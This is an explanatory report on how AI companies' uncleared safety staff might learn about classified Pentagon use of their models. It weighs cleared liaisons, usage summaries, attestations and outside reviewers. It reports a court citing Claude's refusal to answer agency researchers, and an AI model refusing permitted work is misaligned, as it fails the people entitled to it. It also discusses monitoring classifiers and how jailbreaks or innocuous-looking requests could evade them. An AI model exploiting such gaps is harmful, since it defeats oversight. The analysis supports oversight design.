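# Cleared liaisons, usage summaries, government attestations and outside reviewers: informing AI safety staff about classified use of their models

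## What uncleared safety staff cannot see, and the four proposed remedies

American intelligence and defence agencies have run commercial large language models on classified computer networks since 2024. Anthropic's Claude models were among the first, and OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI have since signed agreements too. The safety staff at these companies are researchers who train the models to decline dangerous requests and test them for failures, and policy specialists who write the rules that customers accept. They can learn a good deal about how ordinary commercial customers use the models. Most of them cannot see classified use, because they hold no security clearance and the law forbids anyone to show them the material.

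Four remedies could give uncleared safety staff some information about classified use. A cleared colleague could review the use on their behalf, the government could release declassified summaries of it, the government could formally declare that it has kept to agreed limits, or cleared outsiders could examine the use and report back. Each remedy should be judged by whether it gives staff a basis for objection, meaning information specific and reliable enough that a reasonable employee would act differently if the news were bad than if it were good.

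### Classification, clearance and need to know

The US government classifies information by the harm that its disclosure could do. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets out the three standard levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level.

A person with a clearance must also have a need to know, so she can see only the classified information that her own task requires. Agencies enforce this by dividing the material within each classification level into compartments. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told *Fortune* that an analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology, whatever her clearance (Erik German, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, 2026). A safety researcher with a Top Secret clearance but no assignment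 on a given programme would know no more about it than her uncleared colleagues.

Clearing everyone would therefore help less than it seems, and the rules make it hard to do. Under federal industrial security regulations, a contractor may request clearances only for employees whose contract work requires them, and may not build up a reserve of cleared people. The government must carry out a background investigation for every clearance. The company itself must also pass vetting before its employees can handle classified information. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

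Clearances are also generally limited to US citizens, though a few foreigners with rare expertise can get limited access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are citizens, so the rule excludes a smaller share, but a company that staffed its safety teams only with cleared people would still lose many of its best researchers. Those who did get clearances would learn more, but they would have to promise lifelong secrecy and could not tell their colleagues what they learned without permission.

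### The path of one request

German illustrates how such a system works with an imaginary Iraq analyst who wants the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. She types the question into an assistant on a secure network. The software first searches a private library containing only documents that her duties entitle her to read. It then passes what it finds to a commercial model on secure servers, which uses those passages to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The exchange does not change the model, and operators often set these systems to erase questions and answers when the session ends.

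Analysts usually use a model through other companies rather than directly from its maker. German reports that, under a 2024 deal, Claude ran on a software platform operated by Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and on Amazon Web Services' cloud. The agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026. From March 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since that year) used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, also on partners' platforms. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic advertised that this version refuses less often when given classified material, so researchers' findings about the public Claude may not hold for it.

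The fullest public account of what Anthropic can see of this traffic is the 27 August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On the commercial Claude, safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The company cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Its usage policy is only a contractual limit, which it cannot enforce technically, and it lacks "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon uses Claude. The cloud providers and the Pentagon also evaluate the model before each deployment, and Anthropic responds to their feedback.

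These findings rest on Anthropic's own sworn evidence. The company had a reason to stress how little it can see, because the government was accusing it of holding a back door into military systems. But the government offered no rebuttal, and it later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

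*A Tale of Three Contracts*, which the blogger thezvi wrote in early March 2026 from public and private sources, conflicts with the court's later account. It describes a fuller safety stack for Claude Gov, including classifiers that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers stationed with the customer who could monitor queries. The court's account deserves more weight because it is more recent and rests on sworn statements. Both could be partly right if a few cleared engineers saw queries while working at a customer's site but the company itself had no access. In either case, only people cleared to read the prompts would have seen them.

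A company that serves its own model can monitor more of its use, because it operates the systems that requests pass through and can keep logs and run its classifiers on live traffic. OpenAI's 2026 agreement is closer to this arrangement, with cloud deployment, a safety stack that OpenAI runs itself and company engineers embedded with the military. But logs of classified requests are still classified, so only cleared employees with a need to know could open them. It is also hard to tell from outside how much OpenAI is allowed to inspect. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They include an OpenAI amendment with a section headed "System Oversight", but the government had blacked out all the text under that heading. The Google and xAI documents have no such section,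 but its absence shows little because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Even a company's chief executive can lack information about classified use of its models. According to *The Intercept*, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and he said he did not know. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that US Central Command used Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets.

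### The contracts and the break with Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed the prototype agreements behind the present arrangements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept dates all four to July, while Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, dates OpenAI's to mid-June and found that the government had committed only $2 million of the possible $200 million. Agreements of this type fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, and the public database USASpending.gov does not list them. Employees may therefore have trouble finding out even what their company has sold to the military.

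The agreements did let the companies receive sensitive information, including briefings on military missions and threats, to guide product development. The government had thus accepted that the people who build an AI company's tools need to know something about operations.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, which as late as April 2026 handled only unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept use for "all lawful purposes". This contract term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, subject to any limits the contract adds. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions, keeping those against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon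 contract for AI services include such a term. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He formally made the designation on 3 March, under two separate statutes. OpenAI's amended contract for classified networks is also dated 27 February. Google and xAI reached follow-up agreements for classified networks as well.

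The Pentagon's case for blacklisting Anthropic included a complaint that bears on what a company may ask. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in the memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

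Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But in Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

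The law firm Steptoe explains how the two rulings can coexist in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The D.C. Circuit read the statute before it as requiring no hostile intent, so a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during operations was enough. The majority cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use.

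The litigation was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials backed the request (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive three times since 2018.

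It is unclear from outside whether the Pentagon still uses Claude. When asked on CNBC on 20 November, Michael answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He added that the Pentagon did not use it for supply chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves many other uses possible.

### The four remedies

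Only the government can declassify information, so an official has to approve whatever reaches uncleared staff under three of the four remedies. Under the other, government attestations, the government writes the text itself.

A cleared liaison is an employee of the AI company, such as an ombudsperson, who holds a clearance and examines classified use on behalf of colleagues without one. The government would have to accept that this task gives her a need to know. Where Palantir or Amazon hosts the model, she would also need access to records that her employer does not hold. She could then read contracts and incident reports and sample the prompts, but government security reviewers would have to approve anything she wanted to pass on. Staff would mainly receive her judgement of whether things are in order, with few of the facts behind it. OpenAI's embedded engineers are already in a similar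 position, but their contractual job, as The Intercept describes it, is to help government employees set up and use the system rather than to represent their colleagues at the company.

A usage summary is an unclassified report of classified use in totals or categories, with operational detail removed. The Pentagon or the platform operator, whichever holds the records, would count requests by purpose, along with refusals and alarms. An official with authority to declassify would then decide which figures to release and how coarse to make them. Safety staff would receive a table, perhaps every quarter. Claude Gov's risk scores are an obvious source, though Anthropic cannot access them and they cover only what the scoring method detects. If operators erase the text of each session, nobody can later recount the same requests by different categories.

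An attestation is a formal statement by the government that its use has kept to agreed limits. Government officials choose which records to check, and staff receive only a short signed statement. Two promises from early 2026 come close, but they concerned future conduct, while a full attestation would report the result of a check on a past period. thezvi reports that the Pentagon, in its talks with Anthropic, offered to affirm that it would ensure human oversight of the AI system "as appropriate", a qualification that Anthropic's lawyers read as a loophole. OpenAI announced in March that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. Poulson pointed out that OpenAI had an active contract at the time with US Cyber Command, which has shared its chief with the NSA. Cyber Command is a military command, so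 the affirmation may well have been accurate, but it did not rule out work for the military's hackers.

An outside reviewer is a cleared person or body, employed by neither the company's management nor the government customer, who examines use or contracts and reports to staff. A reviewer can learn from the contracts what the government is permitted to do, but needs the logs, and the consent of whoever holds them, to learn what it has done. Government officials would clear the report before staff saw it. Staff would then receive the findings and, if the terms allowed, a list of what the reviewer requested but did not get. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a related argument to The Intercept. She said that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessment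 would serve the public better. She was discussing risk forecasts that companies give the Pentagon, and her concern was informing the public rather than company staff. The Pentagon and the cloud providers already evaluate models before deployment, but these evaluations cannot replace an outside reviewer, because the customer helps run them and they measure a model's answers to test prompts before analysts have used it.

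## The case for informing staff through cleared colleagues, reports and reviewers

OpenAI has made the fullest public case that a company can supply a model for classified work and still know whether the customer respects the company's limits. OpenAI relies on cleared employees and on software that checks requests as they arrive. Some of its own staff, and some outside lawyers and writers, think such checks could work but want someone independent of management to do them. Under either arrangement, researchers without clearances depend on someone else to check how the model is used.

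### OpenAI's published safeguards

OpenAI described its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February 2026 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It named three "red lines", or uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The model runs only in the cloud, not on edge devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI therefore operates the model itself and can run and update its own classifiers, programs that score requests for signs of prohibited use. It claimed this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. According to thezvi in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, chief executive Sam Altman told a staff meeting the day before that the government would not force the model to do a task it refused.

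OpenAI also promised that cleared engineers would work alongside the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Before the deal, OpenAI wanted cleared researchers to track how the military used its technology and to advise the government on risks, according to a source cited in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

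If an OpenAI classifier flagged a request, a cleared researcher who knew the model well could examine it, judge whether it crossed a red line, and press the customer to stop. OpenAI said it could end the contract over a violation. The company would not have to rely on the government's account of what had happened. According to the court, Anthropic had no such check on the use of Claude Gov. But thezvi, writing before the court ruled, believed that Anthropic already had a safety stack and embedded engineers, and criticised OpenAI for presenting its own as new.

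### The contract language

The contract excerpt OpenAI published allows use for "all lawful purposes" and then adds some limits. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. Intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and several other authorities. The contract rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It allows use for domestic law enforcement only where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

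Most of these limits refer to existing law or to policies that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI answered that the contract applies the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes this because the contract's opening clause refers to applicable law without giving a date.

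On 2 March, after protests from staff and the public, OpenAI published two more sentences. The first provides that, in line with applicable laws, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data it buys. The original text had named only "private information", which left open the use of location, browsing and financial records from data brokers, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out. Axios also reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. The new sentences added nothing on autonomous weapons.

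A cleared researcher needs this wording to judge whether a request is a breach. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match purchased phone-location records with the people who attended a protest. Under the February text, the researcher would have struggled to call this a breach, because the government could have argued that records anyone could buy were not private. The March text gives her a better case, provided she can show the tracking was deliberate.

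### Barak's and Mulligan's defences

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defended the agreement in a personal capacity on 3 March. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), he wrote that he would have preferred his company to stay out of weapons and spying. He accepted that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect, and noted that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed it. But he thought critics were paying too much attention to the contract's wording, and that the true test would be the safeguards OpenAI built and its ability to monitor use.

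His main argument is that a safety stack, though never perfect, does not need to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because mass surveillance takes a great many requests. If, for example, a classifier had a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching each prohibited request, independently of the others, the chance that none of 10,000 such requests would be caught is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000.

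The calculation assumes that the classifier's chances of catching each request are independent. If every prohibited request looks like ordinary data analysis, the classifier will miss them all for the same reason, and more requests will not help. If it flags legitimate requests just as often as prohibited ones, its alarms will not help operators tell them apart. Barak's argument therefore works only if prohibited requests look at least slightly different from legitimate ones, or if someone studies the pattern across many requests.

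Barak wanted companies to treat government surveillance as they treat biological weapons and cyberattacks, by building tests for the risk, tracking it and reporting on it. Secrecy would keep some of this from the public, but he thought companies "should at least be public about the process". Staff would then learn what checks existed, though not necessarily what the checks had found. He wrote that the contract made success possible but that it was too soon to know whether it was enough. In a separate post that thezvi reproduces, he said neither OpenAI's contract nor Anthropic's original one was good enough and called for legislation.

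Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships and once held senior posts at the Pentagon and the Justice Department, put more trust in the law. Critics doubted that the government would obey the law but also praised Anthropic for insisting on red lines in its contract. "We cannot have it both ways", she wrote, arguing that a government willing to twist a statute would also twist a contract. She proposed letting the democratic process settle what is lawful, using the contract to set expectations, and adding safeguards and cleared engineers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reports that she called technical controls "often more reliable than contract clauses".

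thezvi, a critic of the deal, thought that she had an excellent point. His explanation for why Anthropic's terms might have held anyway was that the Pentagon could not have hidden surveillance on that scale from the company, because word would have leaked. The court's later findings weaken this reply, since Anthropic had no direct view of the Pentagon's use and would have had to depend on a leak.

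Anyone who accepts Mulligan's argument that the government will twist contracts should expect little from its attestations, and should worry about which figures officials choose to put in a usage summary. A cleared colleague or outside reviewer who can examine the records directly relies less on the government's word, although officials still decide what either may pass on.

### What OpenAI left out

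OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many safety researchers held clearances, how many would work on the Pentagon's systems, or what "in the loop" meant. The researchers might read live requests, see only those that a classifier flags, or just advise the engineers occasionally. OpenAI added only that they would help improve the systems over time, which sounds closer to product development than to checking on the customer. A national security lawyer consulted for *All Lawful Use* was very sceptical that the Pentagon would give company personnel a meaningful role in sensitive work.

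OpenAI also left open whether cleared researchers could tell their colleagues anything. Under the plan that Axios described before the deal, the researchers would have advised the government. Dave Kasten, who has worked for government contractors, asked on social media who could act if the technical controls reported a problem, since the report would be classified. In the exchange, which thezvi reproduces, he named the Pentagon's inspector general, Congress and the press as possible recipients, but not uncleared colleagues.

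A cleared researcher's task would also be narrower than some staff might hope. Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Altman told employees on 3 March that OpenAI could not weigh in on individual uses, such as whether particular military operations were good or bad. The researcher could look for breaches of the red lines, but would have no mandate to answer a colleague who objected to a particular bombing campaign.

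Even the scope of the contract reached some employees by word of mouth. Noam Brown, a well-known OpenAI researcher, posted that Mulligan had told him the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert action and covert intelligence gathering (Fortune, 2026). This specifically answered a question that worried many critics, but Brown was relying on the executive in charge of the partnership, and colleagues who read his post were relying on his account of what Mulligan said.

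### The call for independent lawyers

OpenAI staff and outside analysts proposed a more reliable source, independent lawyers who would review the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety employee, publicly asked for "independent legal counsel" to analyse the March language. She later reposted legal opinions for and against it, Gold reports.

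The reason for the proposal is that the managers who negotiated the agreement also chose which clauses to publish, and this conflict of interest gave them an incentive to pick the most reassuring ones. Definitions or remedies elsewhere in a contract can weaken a clause that looks strong by itself. A lawyer who had read the whole document could tell employees whether the excerpts meant what management claimed, without showing them the text.

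Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that without the full text of OpenAI's contract, the public could only choose whether to trust the company, and he hoped that its employees had more information. In the same comments, which thezvi quotes, he called the March language a significant improvement and accepted that a defence contractor might not be allowed to publish its contract.

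Reviewing contracts also requires less access than inspecting prompts. The government has released many contract documents to The Intercept, so it does not treat all such material as classified. A lawyer without a clearance could probably read much of it if the company and the Pentagon agreed.

*All Lawful Use* advised employees to ask for as much of the contract as they could get and to discuss it with a lawyer under attorney-client privilege. It also suggested asking OpenAI's leaders whether the safeguards would block a lawful use that crossed a red line, who decides whether a use is unlawful, and what OpenAI can do if it disagrees. The answers could give a researcher grounds to object. If she learned that the contract forbade OpenAI from blocking lawful requests, for example, she would know that the company had much less control over its safety stack than it had claimed.

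Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, found several possible loopholes in just the two March sentences. In an analysis that thezvi reproduces, he read them as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might. This lawyer would argue that analysing purchased location data is not surveillance, because FISA defines surveillance narrowly as the interception of communications. He would argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so neither word covers a single query for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. He would also argue that "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain prohibition. Carson himself thought the language was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

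Barak debated the same clause with readers in the comments under *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. One commenter, Tom, who had analysed the language in a post on LessWrong, argued that a contract exists to give a company some remedy when trust fails. If the wording is ambiguous, he said, OpenAI may not dare to end the contract, because it could lose in court and owe heavy damages. He quoted the procurement law expert Jessica Tillipman, who noted that contractors usually cannot terminate over a breach by the government, though OpenAI might have negotiated broader rights. Barak agreed that the wording would matter in court but thought a court case highly unlikely. He added that if one did arise over mass surveillance, it would help to expose the practice.

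Tom thought the details of the clause mattered less than letting an outside party, or many employees, read the whole contract. He asked whether Barak had read it himself, but Barak's reply did not address the question.

A commenter then warned that the Pentagon could lawfully "jailbreak" the model by crafting prompts that get around its safeguards. If OpenAI had agreed to zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no record of requests and answers, it might never find out. OpenAI's published terms do not make clear whether it had. Barak answered that his field already faced such problems with biological and cyber risks, and that mass surveillance would require jailbreaking the model on a large scale without being detected. A further comment raised a harder problem, that surveillance could look exactly like innocent data analysis to anyone without the context. Barak conceded that detecting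 it would require different methods, and said he was glad that the intelligence agencies were excluded for now, because legitimate and abusive work there might be harder to tell apart.

The commenter asked Barak to estimate how likely OpenAI was to prevent lawful mass surveillance if the Pentagon set out in bad faith to conduct it. The commenter thought even 50 percent would be optimistic. Barak did not give a figure in reply.

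### The premises behind both views

OpenAI's defenders and its reformers both assume that some oversight is better than none. A cleared researcher who sees a small part of the classified traffic might catch a breach that nobody outside the Pentagon would otherwise notice. The assumption fails if weak oversight reassures staff who would otherwise have demanded stronger oversight. It can be tested against the records of older oversight bodies, which show what people with partial access found and missed.

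OpenAI's plan also assumes that colleagues with technical skill are better placed than officials to spot misuse. They know how the model behaves and can recognize attempts to evade its safeguards. The reformers make a similar claim for lawyers who know contracts. But officials know the purpose of an operation and the source of its data, which a prompt may not reveal. One of Barak's examples weakens his own side's case. He imagines AI agents replacing tax authority staff, and observes that an agent told to audit someone might not know that its superiors chose the target for political reasons. A colleague who read the log of that request might not know either. Comparing who uncovered past abuses, and what information they had, could test whether technical reviewers do better in practice.

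The argument that refusing military work hands it to less careful suppliers also supports both views. Gold reports that Altman told staff on 3 March that governments should work with companies like OpenAI that enforce safety standards, rather than those with fewer protections. He hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to tolerate a safety stack that annoyed it. thezvi believed that OpenAI acted partly out of concern that xAI's Grok would otherwise be the only model left on classified networks.

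The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI reached its agreement the same day. But Axios had reported before the deal that the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude if other leading companies adopted Anthropic's limits, since few saw Grok as a full substitute.

It is harder to test whether the replacement was less careful. Barak considered OpenAI's contract at least as strong as Anthropic's original one, while thezvi argued that OpenAI had accepted terms that Anthropic rejected as meaningless. Reading both contracts in full could settle much of that dispute, but comparing how the safeguards work in practice would also require classified records. An uncleared researcher who stays at OpenAI because she believes it is the more careful supplier therefore depends on someone else to check whether she is right.

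## The case against relying on such channels

Two groups reject, for opposite reasons, the idea that an intermediary should tell uncleared staff about classified use. Hundreds of Google employees argued in April 2026 that their company could be sure of avoiding harm only by refusing all classified work. Pentagon officials hold that a supplier should not supervise lawful military operations, and OpenAI's chief executive has told his own staff much the same.

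### The Google employees' letter

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, while it was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified networks. They worked in divisions including Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. More than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, and a third asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

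CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work* reports that the employees wrote that working so close to the technology gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses. They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but said their concern "extends beyond" those two. They argued that Google could "guarantee" it had no part in such harms only by rejecting all classified workloads. Otherwise, they said, the harms might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

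Many classified networks are air-gapped, or physically cut off from the public internet, so Google could not watch from its own offices what analysts ask Gemini or what it answers. A cleared employee could still work at a terminal inside the network, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that the Pentagon's word would be the only safeguard. Secrecy rules would still limit what she could tell her colleagues.

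They also had reason to doubt that a limit to "lawful" uses would protect anyone. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, which carries the *Washington Post*'s account, notes that President Trump had threatened that month to bomb every bridge and power plant in Iran. Experts told the *Post* that this would violate international law. If the officials who order an operation also decide whether it is lawful, the limit does little to restrain them.

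Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who signed the letter, told Bloomberg that the company had mainly responded to worried staff by encouraging them to trust its leaders to sign good contracts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a harsher charge against OpenAI in a March memo, saying Anthropic had refused to help stage "safety theatre" for the benefit of workers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026). Although Amodei was attacking a competitor that had just replaced his company, the Google signatories would have the same worry about a cleared colleague who could reassure them but not warn them.

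### The policy behind the claim that safeguards are unenforceable

Google had proposed contract language to prevent Gemini's use in domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The letter's organisers replied that this language was unenforceable because Pentagon policy prohibits outside entities from imposing controls on its AI systems, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). One organiser said the main issue was which technical protections a company may apply, according to Harici's *Google employees urge CEO Pichai to reject classified Pentagon AI contract*.

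AFP did not name the policy, but the organisers probably meant Defense Secretary Hegseth's order of 9 January, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Hegseth required "any lawful use" language in contracts and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This rules out contractual limits on lawful uses but does not expressly prohibit technical controls, so the organisers' description was somewhat broader than the text.

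The contract that Google signed the next day was close to what they had feared. Under its terms, the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, and "should not be used" for either. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and had committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI likewise told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

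Government policy moved closer to the organisers' description on 5 June, when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or to modify it materially, without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law permits, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. A company could still use a classifier that blocks requests, but only with the government's approval.

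Both documents restrict a company's power to limit or stop the Pentagon's use of a model, but neither prohibits an agency from letting a cleared person examine that use and report on it. The signatories complained that they lacked both knowledge and the power to intervene, and current policy leaves more room to inform them than to let them intervene.

### What might satisfy the signatories

The organisers left open the possibility of classified work in the future. The sentence about a guarantee begins with "Currently" in The Next Web's version, though the *Washington Post* left the word out. One organiser told AFP that "right now" there was no way to ensure that Google's tools would not cause terrible harm, and another called on the company to reject classified workloads "for now". The organisers also promised to keep organising until Google drew "clear, enforceable lines".

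The organisers may have meant that the safeguards on offer were too weak and that better ones could change their minds. If they meant "guarantee" literally, no remedy would be enough, because any monitor can miss something, and they would have had little reason to write "currently".

To meet their objections, a channel would have to cover the requests themselves as well as the contract. It would also have to cover more than surveillance and autonomous weapons, since one organiser worried about "targeting innocent civilians", which could happen even with a person approving every strike. Someone would also need the authority to suspend a use, or Google would have to commit in advance to withdrawing if a reviewer reported certain findings. Otherwise, staff might receive an accurate report of a harm that nobody at Google could stop.

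Some employees might settle for less. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff should use what little leverage they had to get leaders to "at least commit to more transparency", and that many colleagues did not know about the deal. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that the signatories also asked Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and to set up an ethics board that includes employees to evaluate proposed military deals. However, Miller (2026) writes in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* that they proposed no alternative framework. Even if Quartz is right, a board that approves deals in advance would not learn how the Pentagon used Gemini afterwards.

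### The argument from democratic authority

On 3 March, four days after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, Sam Altman told employees at a company-wide meeting that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* quotes this from a partial transcript that CNBC obtained, and reports him as saying that operational decisions rest with Hegseth. In NDTV's syndicated report, *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a person familiar with the meeting said that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on how to apply the technology, but not to its views on particular operations.

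Altman was describing the terms his customer had set, but the Pentagon's Emil Michael defended them on principle. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply", he told reporters in February, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Michael called it "not democratic" for a company to add its own rules on top of these, since it would be making policy without having been elected. He did want guardrails tuned for military work.

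Michael also objected on practical grounds. He told Pirate Wires that during the talks, Anthropic wanted to judge for itself any case outside its terms. He answered that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need. A commander who had to ask a supplier for permission during an attack might get the answer too late.

In NSPM-11, Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping the use of AI within the Constitution and the law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of command that runs from the voters, who elect the president, to the soldier. An AI company's employees are not in that chain. Voters did not choose these employees and cannot remove them, and the employees disagree among themselves about which wars are just.

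This argument is strong against giving staff a veto but weaker against telling them anything. A researcher who resigns after learning that the Pentagon used her model in a way she considers wrong changes only whom she works for. Altman told his employees that they could not make operational decisions but, in the published accounts of the meeting, did not say whether they could learn about operations afterwards.

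Officials might answer that information gives employees leverage. If hundreds of researchers learned during a war that their model was helping to choose targets, they could threaten to leave together, and the military could lose engineers it relied on. The Pentagon has already shown that it dislikes questions. According to Fortune (2026), Michael traced the feud with Anthropic partly to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, after which Anthropic asked Palantir about the use of its AI. Anthropic has denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, but that would not rule out a question to Palantir.

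The podcaster Robert Wiblin answers a related charge, that people who long demanded government oversight of AI are hypocrites if they object when the government takes control. Wiblin, who had demanded oversight himself, argues that supporting it does not oblige anyone to support officials who pressure a company into allowing domestic mass surveillance, because people care about what the government decides as well as who decides. His argument supports the employees' right to object but does not establish a right to classified information.

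### Google's reply

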